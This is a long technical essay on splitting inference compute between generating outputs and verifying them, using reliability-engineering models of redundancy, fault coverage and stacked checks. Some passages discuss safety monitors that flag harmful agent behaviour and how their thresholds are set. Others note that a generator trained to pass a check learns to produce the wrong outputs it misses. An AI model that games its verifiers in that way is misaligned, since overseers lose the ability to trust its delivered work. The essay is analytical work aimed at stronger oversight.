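# Dividing inference compute between generating and verifying under a safety budget

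## The allocation problem and the quantities in it

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to work on a task. A system built around a language model can use more of it by running a larger model, trying again after a failure, or checking the result, and an operator with a fixed allowance must divide that allowance among these uses. Reliability engineering, which predicts how often machines with fallible parts will fail, deals with a similar problem in which a designer with a limited budget must decide which spare parts and inspections to buy.

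Suppose a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run commands, receives a bug report about Django, a web framework. It must write a patch. Its patches are sometimes wrong, and the operator has a little more compute available per bug. A stronger model would get the patch right more often. Another check, such as a second model that reads the patch and runs its own tests, would stop some wrong patches and also a few right ones. Another attempt after a rejection would fix some of the bugs that would otherwise end with no patch.

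These uses compete, and *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured how much. It ran agents on 40 software tasks under a ceiling of 12,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). Agents that started work immediately solved the task in 59.6% of their runs. Agents that planned first solved it in 36.2%, and nearly half of their runs hit the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling did not help the first group but raised the planners' rate to 51.2%. The experimenters had hidden the bug report from the planner, so poor plans explain part of the gap, but the recovery suggests that planning had also used up tokens the repair needed. A check that draws on the same ceiling can also use up those tokens.

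### Verifiers and their errors

The generator is the model that produces candidate outputs. A verifier is any procedure that judges whether a candidate is correct, such as a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), or a second language model. A check is one run of a verifier on one output. A monitor is a verifier used specifically to detect harmful or unauthorized behavior so that someone can stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in similar terms and puts its overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

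Two rates describe a check. The true acceptance rate, τ, is the share of good outputs it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad outputs it accepts. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is good by τ/f, the check's likelihood ratio, so a check with a ratio of 1 is useless.

Real checks often do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written Django patches at three effort settings. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the right ones. The stricter standard is open to dispute. For 32 of the 55, the bug report may not require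 what the failing test checks, so some of those acceptances may have been fair. But checks were similarly weak in mathematics, where Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a pool of eight language-model judges accepted 93.1% of right answers to competition problems and 50.7% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

"False positive" can refer to opposite errors. Iyengar uses it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. In work on monitors, such as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), it means harmless activity that the monitor flags. Acceptance rates avoid this confusion. A monitor that flags 2% of harmless runs and 70% of harmful ones has a true acceptance rate of 98% and a false acceptance rate of 30%.

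An escape is a bad output that the system accepts and delivers. The number of escapes depends on both the check and how often the generator errs. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewing patches at medium effort, accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches and 26 of the 55 wrong ones. They counted 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests as wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, 833 would be correct and 167 wrong, and the reviewer would accept about 785 of the correct patches and 79 of the wrong ones. The share of correct patches would rise from 83.3% before review to 90.9% among those delivered. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, the same reviewer would raise that share from 50% to only 66.6%.

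"Escape rate" can mean several things. Here it is 7.9% as a share of all patches submitted, or 9.1% as a share of those delivered. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) uses the phrase for the false acceptance rate, which is 47% here.

The remaining 136 patches end in abstention, meaning the system delivers nothing because it accepted no candidate. Of these, 48 were correct. The reviewer therefore roughly halved the escapes but also reduced the number of correct patches delivered, so an operator who counts only solved bugs would see a loss. Iyengar measured such a loss in software agents limited to one attempt per issue. Filtering that attempt through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent had no second try.

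Whether a system should abstain depends on how bad a wrong output would be. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits Chow (1970) with the optimal rule, which is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. If a right output is worth 1, a wrong one −L, and an abstention 0, then delivering an output that is right with probability q yields q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only if q exceeds L/(1 + L). The system should therefore deliver an output only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when L = 1, or more than 90% likely when L = 9.

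### Choosing the best answer and blocking a dangerous one

When a system generates N candidates, coverage is the probability that at least one is correct. (In selective classification, the same word means the share of questions a model chooses to answer.) If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a generator that is right half the time reaches about 94% with four attempts. High coverage is of little use without a way to find the right candidate. On a set of competition problems, Iyengar reports coverage of 98% for many samples from one small model, while self-consistency, which returns the most common answer among the samples, stayed near 43%.

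Finding the best candidate is a ranking problem. In best-of-N selection, a verifier scores all N candidates and the system returns the top one. Blocking a dangerous output requires judging that output alone against a fixed standard, with the option of delivering nothing. *ZeroPoint* (2026), which describes a small model for choosing among listed options, explains that adding the same amount to every option's score leaves the choice among them unchanged and affects only comparisons with an absolute level, such as the decision to abstain. A verifier can therefore be good at ranking candidates but unfit for blocking dangerous ones.

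Many reward models can rank ten answers without indicating whether any of them is acceptable. They are trained on pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one, and Rho and Lee point out that such data determine the scores only up to an arbitrary constant. On hard prompts, best-of-N then returns the best of several unacceptable answers, and in their experiments these failures more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Rho and Lee let the people labeling the data reject every answer, which sets the zero of the scale at the point where an answer becomes acceptable. A system that withheld answers scoring below a calibrated threshold had 70% fewer of these failures.

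The proportion of bad cases also matters differently in selection and monitoring. Selection needs only one good candidate, and the bad ones do no harm if the system never picks them. A monitor checks runs that are nearly all harmless. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it raises 90 true alarms and about 20,000 false ones. Review capacity therefore determines the operating point, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* accordingly sets its threshold from harmless traffic alone.

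### What solutions and checks cost

A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, built a cost model on this estimate for generative verifiers, language models that reason in text before they judge a solution. Let one model write S solutions of T_S tokens each and then verify every solution V times, at T_V tokens per verification. The total is

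2P(T_S·S + T_V·S·V) operations.

Write λ for T_V/T_S, the length of a verification relative to a solution, and divide by the cost of one solution, 2P·T_S. What remains is

C(S,V) = S(1 + λV).

In one of Singhi and colleagues' set-ups, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote solutions of up to 1,024 tokens and verifications of up to 2,048, so λ = 2. A full-length solution takes about 1.6 × 10^13 operations, which is the unit of C. A budget of 72 units allows 72 solutions with no verification, 24 solutions with one verification each, or 8 solutions with four each. Going from 72 solutions to 8 lowers coverage but improves the chance of recognizing a right answer if one is present. The best split has to be found by experiment, though they found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of verifications per solution as the budget rises.

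The generator and verifier can be different models. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) counts their parameters separately, which multiplies λ in the formula by the ratio of verifier size to generator size. A verifier half as large as the generator, writing verdicts as long as the solutions, uses half a unit of compute per check. In practice, the compute per check varies widely. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor that reasons in text about each action uses at least 4 to 8 times as much compute as the agent's own turn, for agents that use all their parameters on every token. A readout of the agent's internal activity adds about a hundred-millionth of the agent's compute. The total also depends on how often the verifier runs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking every step of a coding agent raised total compute to between 2.1 and 3.9 times that of an unchecked run.

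The formula leaves out the tokens a model reads, which is acceptable for a short mathematics problem but a poor approximation for software. In *LoLBench* (2026), coding agents on large systems read about 11 times as many fresh input tokens as they wrote, and verification was the second-largest consumer of that input. A reviewer that reads half a codebase and writes a one-line verdict has a tiny λ but is still expensive to run. Prices per review, where available, are a better guide to cost. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a review by Haiku, the smallest of the three models, cost $0.0078 at high effort, while one by Opus at medium effort cost $0.0946. Haiku accepted 51% of the wrong patches and Opus 47%, but a sample of 55 patches is too small to show whether that difference is real.

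### Two meanings of "safety budget"

The inference budget is the compute allowed per task for generating and checking together. "Safety budget" can mean a cap on the compute used for checking, or a cap on the escapes the operator will tolerate.

Each meaning gives an optimization problem. Let x stand for a complete plan (which generator, how many checks, what to do after a rejection), K(x) for its compute and E(x) for its escape rate. If compute is capped at B, the operator minimizes E(x) subject to K(x) ≤ B. If the escape rate is capped at ε, the operator minimizes K(x) subject to E(x) ≤ ε. Both problems give the same tradeoff curve between compute and escape rate. Suppose the best plan within 2 units of compute lets through 1% of outputs as escapes, and no plan using less compute does as well. An operator who caps escapes at 1% and minimizes compute will then arrive at a plan with the same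 compute and the same escape rate.

The two problems mirror each other exactly only if both count the same compute. A cap on checking alone ignores the generator, so an operator could meet it by using a larger generator, whose compute the cap doesn't count. Both problems also need a requirement on deliveries, because otherwise the operator could solve them by rejecting everything, which prevents all escapes and requires no checking. For monitors, the requirement is usually a limit on false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) chooses the alarm threshold that detects the most harmful behavior while flagging at most a fraction α of harmless behavior. It also gives a tidier version without caps, but this requires the operator to assign a value to each detection and a cost to each false alarm. The operator then maximizes the total value of detections minus the costs of false alarms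 and of running the monitor.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) addresses the different question of how a company should divide its whole stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers.

### The running example

A case with round numbers makes the purchases comparable.

| Component | Cost in units | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Small generator | 1 per attempt | right on 80% of attempts |
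| Large generator | 4 per attempt | right on 90% of attempts |
| Check | 0.5 per run | accepts 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones |

The average spend per delivered output may not exceed 6 units. That average includes the compute lost on rejected attempts. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, treat verification as a priced resource in the same way and charge for every retry. If an attempt survives its checks with probability s, and the system keeps trying until one does, a delivery takes 1/s attempts on average. With a generator that costs g and k checks on every attempt, the constraint reads

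(g + 0.5k)/s ≤ 6.

If every check must accept, an extra check raises the numerator and lowers s, so it adds more than the 0.5 units of compute needed to run it. With no rejections, 6 units would cover one large attempt with four checks or one small attempt with ten.

The example's check is better than the reviewers and judges described above, but achievable. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a verifier trained by reinforcement learning rejected 87.4% of incorrect repairs and one trained only on examples rejected 73.0%, so their false acceptance rates were 12.6% and 27.0%. The example's price gap between generators is somewhat small, since in Iyengar's accounts a sample from a 70-billion-parameter model costs 8 to 11 times as much as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. The example also makes two simplifications that matter more than any of these numbers. It gives the check the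 same error rates for both generators, and it assumes that attempts and checks fail independently of one another.

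## How reliability engineering allocates redundancy

Redundancy means including more parts than a task requires, so that the system still works if some of them fail. Extra parts add expense, weight or, for language models, compute, and reliability engineers have developed methods for deciding how many to include and where to put them.

In lectures that reached print in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, supposed that every part of a machine errs with probability ε. Could a designer still combine such parts into a machine whose output errs with probability at most δ, and how small could δ be? The simplest device in the lectures runs three copies of a machine on the same input and takes the majority answer. If each copy errs independently with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³,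 so an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. But the part that takes the vote can fail too. If it errs with probability ε, the error after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A long computation needs many such votes in a row. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles somewhat above ε (about 10% when ε is 8%). If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts toward one half, which makes the output no better than a coin toss.

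A design whose output comes from a single final part can't err less often than that part does. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of N lines and reading it from the share of lines that are on. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines fails 2.7% of the time, and one on bundles of 5,000 lines fails 4 times in a million. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical at the time. A language-model system that ends in a single verifier's verdict still has this limit, because any error in the verdict becomes an error in the result.

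### Series, parallel and voting systems

Unlike von Neumann, engineers who design spacecraft have to limit the number of parts. *Optimum Allocation of Redundancy Among Subsystems Connected in Series* (Bien, 1973), a NASA technical note, defines the standard terms. A series system works only if every stage works. If the stages fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs, so three stages that each work 90% of the time give a system that works 72.9% of the time. A parallel system works if at least one of its n units works, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n when each unit has reliability r.

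A k-out-of-n system needs at least k of its n units. Bien's example is a panel of solar cells that supplies enough power as long as some minimum number of cells survive. Its reliability is the binomial sum

Σ C(n,x) r^x (1 − r)^(n−x), taken from x = k to x = n,

where C(n,x) is the number of ways to choose x units out of n. A series system is the case k = n, and a parallel system is the case k = 1. Von Neumann's majority of three is the case k = 2, n = 3, which engineers call triple modular redundancy. Its reliability is 3r² − 2r³.

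Three units with r = 0.8 give a reliability of 0.992 in parallel but only 0.896 under majority voting. The parallel figure is higher because one working unit is enough, but when the units produce outputs such as answers or patches, something must pick out the good one. Voting only requires comparing the answers, but it fails whenever two of the three are wrong in the same way, and it is less reliable than a single unit when each unit is right less than half the time.

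Both arrangements have counterparts in language models. The coverage of N candidates follows the parallel formula, and self-consistency is a vote, although the winning answer may not have a majority. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) counts majority voting, best-of-N, debate between models and model judges as forms of engineering redundancy. A pipeline in which each agent works on the previous agent's output resembles a series system. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the series formula for such a chain under attack. If agent i returns a wrong result with probability V_i, the chain does so with probability 1 − Π(1 − V_i). A chain of ten agents that each fail 2% of the time would therefore fail about 18% of the time. The formula assumes that every error is fatal, but later agents can sometimes correct earlier mistakes.

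### The redundancy allocation problem

Suppose a system has several stages in series, and the designer may put any number of identical units in parallel at each. Stage i uses units of reliability r_i and cost c_i. The redundancy allocation problem is to choose the numbers n_i so as to

maximize R = Π [1 − (1 − r_i)^(n_i)] subject to Σ c_i n_i ≤ C.

Many papers solve the reverse problem of minimizing cost while meeting a required reliability. Both problems trace out the same tradeoff curve, as do the two versions of a safety budget. Bien calls the allocations on this curve "undominated", meaning no other allocation is as reliable at lower cost.

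A simple rule solves much of this problem. Write q_i for 1 − r_i, the probability that a unit fails. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

ln R = Σ ln(1 − q_i^(n_i)),

so a purchase at one stage adds the same amount to ln R whatever the designer has bought elsewhere. Going from n units to n + 1 at stage i adds

g_i(n) = ln[(1 − q_i^(n+1)) / (1 − q_i^n)].

At each step, the marginal rule adds the unit with the largest g_i(n)/c_i, the gain in log reliability divided by cost. Bien describes a similar rule, "balancing sensitivities", which ranks units by the gain in reliability itself.

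The rule works because returns diminish. The ratio inside the logarithm equals 1 + r_i q_i^n/(1 − q_i^n), which shrinks toward 1 as n grows, so each further unit at a stage gains less than the one before. If the latest purchase gained λ per unit of cost, every earlier purchase gained at least that much, and every unit still on offer would gain at most that much. Another allocation that costs no more would have to replace some of the units bought with units still on offer. It would lose at least λ times the money saved and gain at most λ times the money spent, so it cannot be more reliable. Each allocation that the rule passes through is therefore the best available at its cost.

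For example, suppose a system has two stages and a budget of 8. Each unit for stage A has reliability 0.8 and costs 1, and each unit for stage B has reliability 0.9 and costs 2. The system needs at least one of each.

| Purchase | Gain in ln R per unit of cost | Total cost | System reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A and one B | – | 3 | 0.720 |
| Second A | 0.182 | 4 | 0.864 |
| Second B | 0.048 | 6 | 0.950 |
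| Third A | 0.033 | 7 | 0.982 |
| Fourth A | 0.006 | 8 | 0.988 |

The rule ends with four A units and two B units. The failure rate falls from 28% to 1.2%, with nearly all of the drop coming from the first three units added.

With a budget of 9, the rule misses a better plan. When 1 remains, a third B would add the most reliability per unit of cost, 0.0045, but it costs 2. The rule buys a fifth A instead, which gives a reliability of 0.9897. Three A units and three B units also cost 9 and give 0.9910, but the rule can't reach that plan because it never returns a unit it has bought. Bien found similar gaps in an example with four stages and limits on both money and weight, where the rule produced six of the ten undominated allocations with reliabilities between 0.90 and about 0.95.

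Voting causes a different failure, because adding one voter can lower reliability even when adding two would raise it. Three independent voters with reliability 0.8 reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time. A fourth lowers this to 81.9%, because a majority then requires three votes, and a fifth raises it to 94.2%. A rule that adds one voter at a time, and only when reliability improves, will therefore stop at three.

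*On the computational complexity of reliability redundancy allocation in a series system* (Chern, 1992) proves that some redundancy problems of this family are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with problem size. Even so, Yeh (2022), in *A BAT-based Exact-Solution Algorithm for the Series-Parallel Redundancy Allocation Problem*, solved the field's most cited benchmark exactly within a minute. That benchmark has 14 stages, each with up to eight components of three or four types, and about 7.6 × 10^33 possible designs before the limits on cost and weight apply. An operator who divides a few units of compute between attempts and checks has perhaps a few dozen plans to compare and can evaluate them all. The difficulty for language models is knowing what numbers to put into the formula.

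### Better parts or more parts

So far the designer could choose only how many units to buy. *A Bi-Objective MDP Design approach to redundancy allocation with dynamic maintenance* (Fairley, Shone and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from reliability allocation, in which the layout is fixed and the designer chooses the quality of each part. In the reliability-redundancy problem, the designer chooses both the quality of the parts and their number.

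Suppose the designer can also buy a better A unit that has reliability 0.95 and costs 3, as much as three ordinary A units. The better unit fails 5% of the time, while three ordinary units all fail at once only 0.8% of the time. Within the budget of 8, the best plan that includes the better unit also uses one ordinary A unit and two B units. Its reliability is 0.980, compared with 0.988 for the best plan that uses only ordinary units.

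A ratio used by Castro, Gago and colleagues (2018), in *Exact cost minimization of a series-parallel system*, makes such comparisons quick. The probability that all n copies fail is (1 − r)^n, and its logarithm is n ln(1 − r), so each copy contributes −ln(1 − r) of protection at a price of

c / (−ln(1 − r)) per unit of protection.

Castro and colleagues start with the largest permitted number of every component and remove those with the highest ratio first, as long as the system still meets its reliability target. The ordinary A unit has a ratio of 0.62 and the better one has a ratio of 1.00. The better unit would be the cheaper source of protection only if it cost less than about 1.86.

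Redundancy tends to win in hardware because the price of quality climbs steeply. In the benchmark problems that Yeh (2021), in *Novel General Active Reliability Redundancy Allocation Problems and Algorithm*, uses, a stage with n units of reliability r costs an amount proportional to

(−1000/ln r)^1.5 × [n + e^(n/4)].

Raising a single unit's reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this cost by about 34. Adding a second unit of reliability 0.9 also brings the stage to 0.99, but multiplies the cost by 1.6.

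If the parallel formula applies to the running example's generators, it also favors the small one, which has a ratio of 0.62 against 1.74 for the large one. Four small attempts would all fail only 0.16% of the time, against 10% for one large attempt using the same compute. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes this case for language models in general. It has up to 13 copies of a cheap model vote on each step of a task, and reports that the error rate fell from 5% to 3.4 per million, at 80% less cost than expensive reasoning models. These comparisons leave out the compute needed to pick out the correct answer and assume that attempts fail independently. Without those assumptions, the advantage of many cheap parts can disappear.

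### Failures that go undetected

A spare part helps only if the system detects that the active part has failed and disconnects it. A short circuit, for example, can disable healthy units nearby if the system doesn't isolate it. Engineers call the probability that the system detects and disconnects a failed unit its fault coverage, which differs from the coverage of a set of N candidates. Arnold found in 1973 that the reliability of fault-tolerant systems is very sensitive to fault coverage.

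Let each of n parallel units fail with probability q, and let c be the fault coverage. A unit then works with probability 1 − q, fails and is safely out of the way with probability cq, or fails undetected with probability (1 − c)q. Assume that one undetected failure is enough to bring down the system. The system survives if no unit fails undetected, except in the case where every unit has failed and been disconnected. Its reliability is therefore

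R(n) = [1 − (1 − c)q]^n − (cq)^n.

With c = 1 this is the ordinary parallel formula. With c below 1, the first term shrinks as n grows, because every added unit is one more chance of an undetected failure. Reliability rises while the protection from spares outweighs that danger, and then falls. Comparing R(n + 1) with R(n) puts the peak at the smallest whole number n that is at least

ln[(1 − c)q / (1 − cq)] / ln[cq / (1 − (1 − c)q)].

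For the ordinary A unit, which fails 20% of the time, 95% fault coverage gives this pattern:

| Units | Reliability with c = 1 | Reliability with c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.959 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.951 |

If the same fault coverage applies to stage B, the earlier plan of four A and two B units has a reliability of 0.941. Three A and two B units cost 7 and have a reliability of 0.945. The best plan therefore leaves enough of the budget unspent to buy another unit, which never happens under perfect detection.

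Amari, Dugan and Misra worked out how to maximize the reliability of parallel, series-parallel and voting systems when fault detection is imperfect, in *Optimal reliability of systems subject to imperfect fault-coverage* (1999). Myers reports in *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) that, for parts that are already quite reliable, the optimum over a wide range of realistic values is two copies when each part has its own level of fault coverage, and four when the system relies mainly on voting to choose among the copies.

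Extra copies can do harm or merely stop helping, depending on how the system uses them. The formula above describes active redundancy, in which all units run from the start. Fairley and colleagues contrast this with cold standby, where spares stay idle until the unit in use fails and the system tries to switch to one. *Bounds for the Reliability of Different Redundant Systems* (Schäbe and Shubinsky, 2015) shows that with imperfect switches, reliability approaches a limit as the number of spares grows.

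Resampling is a form of cold standby in which the verifier acts as the switch. The system generates a second candidate only if the verifier rejects the first, and candidates it never generates use no compute and cannot cause an escape. Best-of-N is closer to active redundancy, since the system generates every candidate and any bad one that the verifier overrates can displace a good one. The rise in failures that Rho and Lee saw on hard prompts as N grew is consistent with this.

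### Where the premises fail for language models

Castro and colleagues state the usual assumptions: each component either works or has failed, its reliability is known, components fail independently, and a failed component does not damage the others or the system. Language models satisfy none of these fully. Dependent failures and imperfect detection matter most because they can eliminate the benefit of redundancy.

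An operator can measure a model's failure rate, but the figure holds only for tasks like those in the test. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three models read hazard codes from pages about chemical substances. On pages with a single hazard statement, none of the three failed. On pages with several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 7 of 69 runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on 30 of 70. Rates this far apart can make voting a bad purchase. Put the three observed rates into von Neumann's formula for unequal error probabilities,

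η₁η₂ + η₁η₃ + η₂η₃ − 2η₁η₂η₃,

and a majority vote fails about 4.3% of the time if failures are independent and any two failed models outvote the third. GPT-5-mini alone had no observed failures. That doesn't make its true rate zero, since a model that fails 4% of the time has a fair chance (about 6%) of getting through 70 runs without a failure.

Redundancy also magnifies errors in reliability estimates. If a designer believes that a unit works 80% of the time but it actually works 70% of the time, one unit fails 1.5 times as often as expected, while four in parallel all fail together five times as often as expected. *HACO* (2026), a system that assigns several language-model agents to the same role, guards against this by using different estimates for different decisions. It ranks candidates by their estimated capability and reliability, with a penalty for slow ones. To decide when it has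 enough of them, it uses a pessimistic estimate, capped at 98% for any single candidate, so that an optimistic guess cannot make it stop adding agents too early.

Independence is a harder problem. Von Neumann's bundles needed a step that shuffled the lines at random. Without it, errors could reinforce one another, and a machine with feedback could store a mistake and keep repeating it. Copies of one language model have the same weights and training data, and shuffling their outputs cannot remove an error they all share. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports 3.4 errors per million, which is about the size that independence predicts, since the binomial formula gives about one error per million for 13 voters that err independently 5% of the time. If most of the voters gave the same wrong answer on just one task in 1,000, a common-cause failure, the rate would be at least 1,000 errors per million however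 many copies voted.

Perfect detection is also an unsafe assumption. Iyengar's judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, which gave them a fault coverage of 49.3%. At that coverage, if each unit fails 20% of the time, the formula for undetected failures gives one as the best number of copies, because a second would lower reliability from 0.800 to 0.798. This is the worst case, since the formula assumes that any bad output that gets past the judges ruins the result, and a system that ranks or votes on the remaining outputs may still choose a good one. However, the formula is too optimistic in another respect, because it has no term for a detector that disconnects healthy units. Verifiers do reject correct answers, so they belong among components with two kinds of failure.

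The remaining premise is that a component's quality stays fixed. Von Neumann called a constant error probability unrealistic even for simple switching elements, because errors may depend on the inputs, on earlier events and on which element is involved. A language model's errors depend heavily on the input. Suppose a generator is right on 80% of attempts because it always solves half of the problems and solves the other half 60% of the time. The parallel formula predicts that four attempts will all fail on 0.16% of problems. The true figure is eight times as high, 1.28%, because all the failures occur in the harder half.

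Such differences also affect how to divide a budget among many problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) considers a policy that keeps trying each coding problem until its tests pass. In an example with 120 attempts, the policy uses up its remaining attempts on a very hard problem and never gets to the problems after it. The paper proposes Reset and Discard, which makes one attempt at each problem and puts the failures back in the pool. This guarantees more solved problems at any budget.

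A rejection is therefore also evidence about the problem. In the example with two kinds of problem, a perfect verifier's first rejection means the problem is in the harder half, so the next attempt has a 60% chance of success. A designer who uses the overall rate of 80% for the second attempt will overestimate its benefit.

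## Adding checks

An acceptance is evidence that an output is right, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose an output is right with probability p before the check. The chance that it is right and passes is pτ, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an output is right once it has passed:

odds after = p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

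The first factor is the odds before the check, and the second is the check's likelihood ratio. In the running example, 800 of the small generator's 1,000 outputs are right and 200 are wrong. The check accepts 760 of the right outputs and 40 of the wrong ones, so its ratio is 4.75 and acceptance raises the odds that an output is right from 4:1 to 19:1. A rejection instead multiplies the odds by (1 − τ)/(1 − f), which is 1/16 here, so one in five rejected outputs is right.

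### Stacking independent checks

A second check multiplies the odds by its own ratio, provided it errs independently of the first. Independence here has an exact meaning. Among right outputs, the second check must accept the same share whether or not the first check accepted them, and the same must hold among wrong outputs. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

ln(odds after k checks) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + k ln(τ/f).

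Each acceptance in the running example adds ln 4.75, or 1.56. To bring the error rate among delivered outputs down to δ, the odds must reach (1 − δ)/δ, so the number of checks must satisfy

k ≥ [ln((1 − δ)/δ) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / ln(τ/f).

For an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 2.06, so two checks just miss the target and the operator needs three. An error rate of one in a thousand needs four. Reaching that rate with checks as weak as Iyengar's judges, whose ratio was about 1.8, would take ten independent checks.

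Now let every check have to accept, and let the system generate a new output after each rejection. An attempt survives k checks with probability s = pτ^k + (1 − p)f^k, and each delivery costs (1 + 0.5k)/s units on average. For the small generator this gives:

| Checks | Right among delivered outputs | Units per delivery | Units spent per escape that the last check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 1.00 | – |
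| 1 | 95.0% | 1.88 | 6 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 2.74 | 22 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 3.64 | 104 |
| 4 | 99.95% | 4.60 | 526 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 5.65 | 2,700 |

A sixth check would bring compute use to 6.80 units, above the limit of 6. Each check uses about one unit per delivery, including the extra attempts it causes, and removes roughly four fifths of the remaining escapes. The compute needed to prevent one more escape therefore rises about fivefold with every check.

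*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a general theory of unreliable problem-solvers on this multiplication of odds and proves a threshold theorem. If independent checks have a likelihood ratio above 1, enough of them can push the error rate as low as the operator likes, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. If the ratio is exactly 1, no number of checks helps. Checks with a ratio below 1 also work if the operator reverses their verdicts. Majority voting among attempts has its own threshold, a success rate of one half.

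Adding checks also increases the number of solver attempts needed, because only a share τ^k of right outputs passes all k checks. In Aksu's worked example, a solver is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five checks bring the error rate below one in a thousand but let through only a third of the right answers, so delivering one answer takes about 33 calls, counting both the solver and the checks. Aksu compares this with about 1,400 votes for the same target and puts the saving at roughly two orders of magnitude. The figure of 1,400 comes from an upper bound, and a direct calculation gives about 950 votes, so voting still takes nearly 30 times as many calls as checking.

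An older theorem by Moore and Shannon gives a similar result for systems of unreliable components. Sah (1991) objected that perfect reliability would require infinitely many components, and therefore infinite cost. In the table, too, each added check prevents fewer escapes than the last, and no finite number prevents them all.

Aksu also divides a compute budget among different options using the marginal rule of reliability engineering, with log-odds in place of log reliability. At the optimum, every option still in use adds log-odds at the same rate per unit of compute. This rule makes it easy to compare different kinds of checks. Ignoring the compute used for regeneration, a check that uses twice as much compute as the example's must have a ratio of 4.75², or about 22.6, to match its rate. A judge with a ratio of 1.8 would have to use less than 0.2 units.

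Identical, independent checks each add the same 1.56 to the log-odds, so the rule would put the whole checking budget into whichever kind of check has the best rate. In practice the rate falls as checks are added, partly because regeneration becomes more frequent but mostly because real checks repeat one another's errors. Log-odds are also a poor guide to when to stop. Going from 95.0% to 98.9% right adds as much to the log-odds as going from 99.95% to 99.99%, but it prevents about a hundred times as many escapes.

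### Measuring the ratio

All of these results depend on knowing τ and f. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) describes software that estimates both rates for every verifier as it runs, using cases where tests, later results or human spot checks eventually reveal the correct answer. In a simulation, two checks raised reliability from 55% to 98% and four raised it to 99.9%. The odds rule gives the same values for a ratio of about 6, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about whether real checks are independent.

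That software has a rule worth copying: it rejects an output if the check crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. Suppose the example's check crashes on 5% of outputs. Counting crashes as rejections lowers the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 4.75, though the system needs some extra attempts. Counting them as acceptances lowers the ratio to 4.0. The drop is much larger for a stricter check. If it accepts 95% of right outputs and 1% of wrong ones, counting crashes as acceptances cuts its ratio from 95 to 16.

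The false acceptance rate also depends on where the wrong outputs come from. A generator trained to pass a check tends to produce the wrong outputs that the check misses, so *Odds Law* requires the false acceptance rate against the worst generator, not the average one. If training raised the example's rate from 20% to 40%, the ratio would halve, and 98.2% of the outputs delivered after three checks would be right, instead of 99.8%. Learned reward models are often vulnerable to this, but proof checkers resist it because their rules limit what they accept, whoever wrote the proof.

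### All, any or a majority

Requiring every check to accept is only one way to combine verdicts. The theory of relays has long covered the alternatives. A relay is a switch that can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. A verifier makes the first kind of error when it blocks a correct output and the second when it lets a wrong one through.

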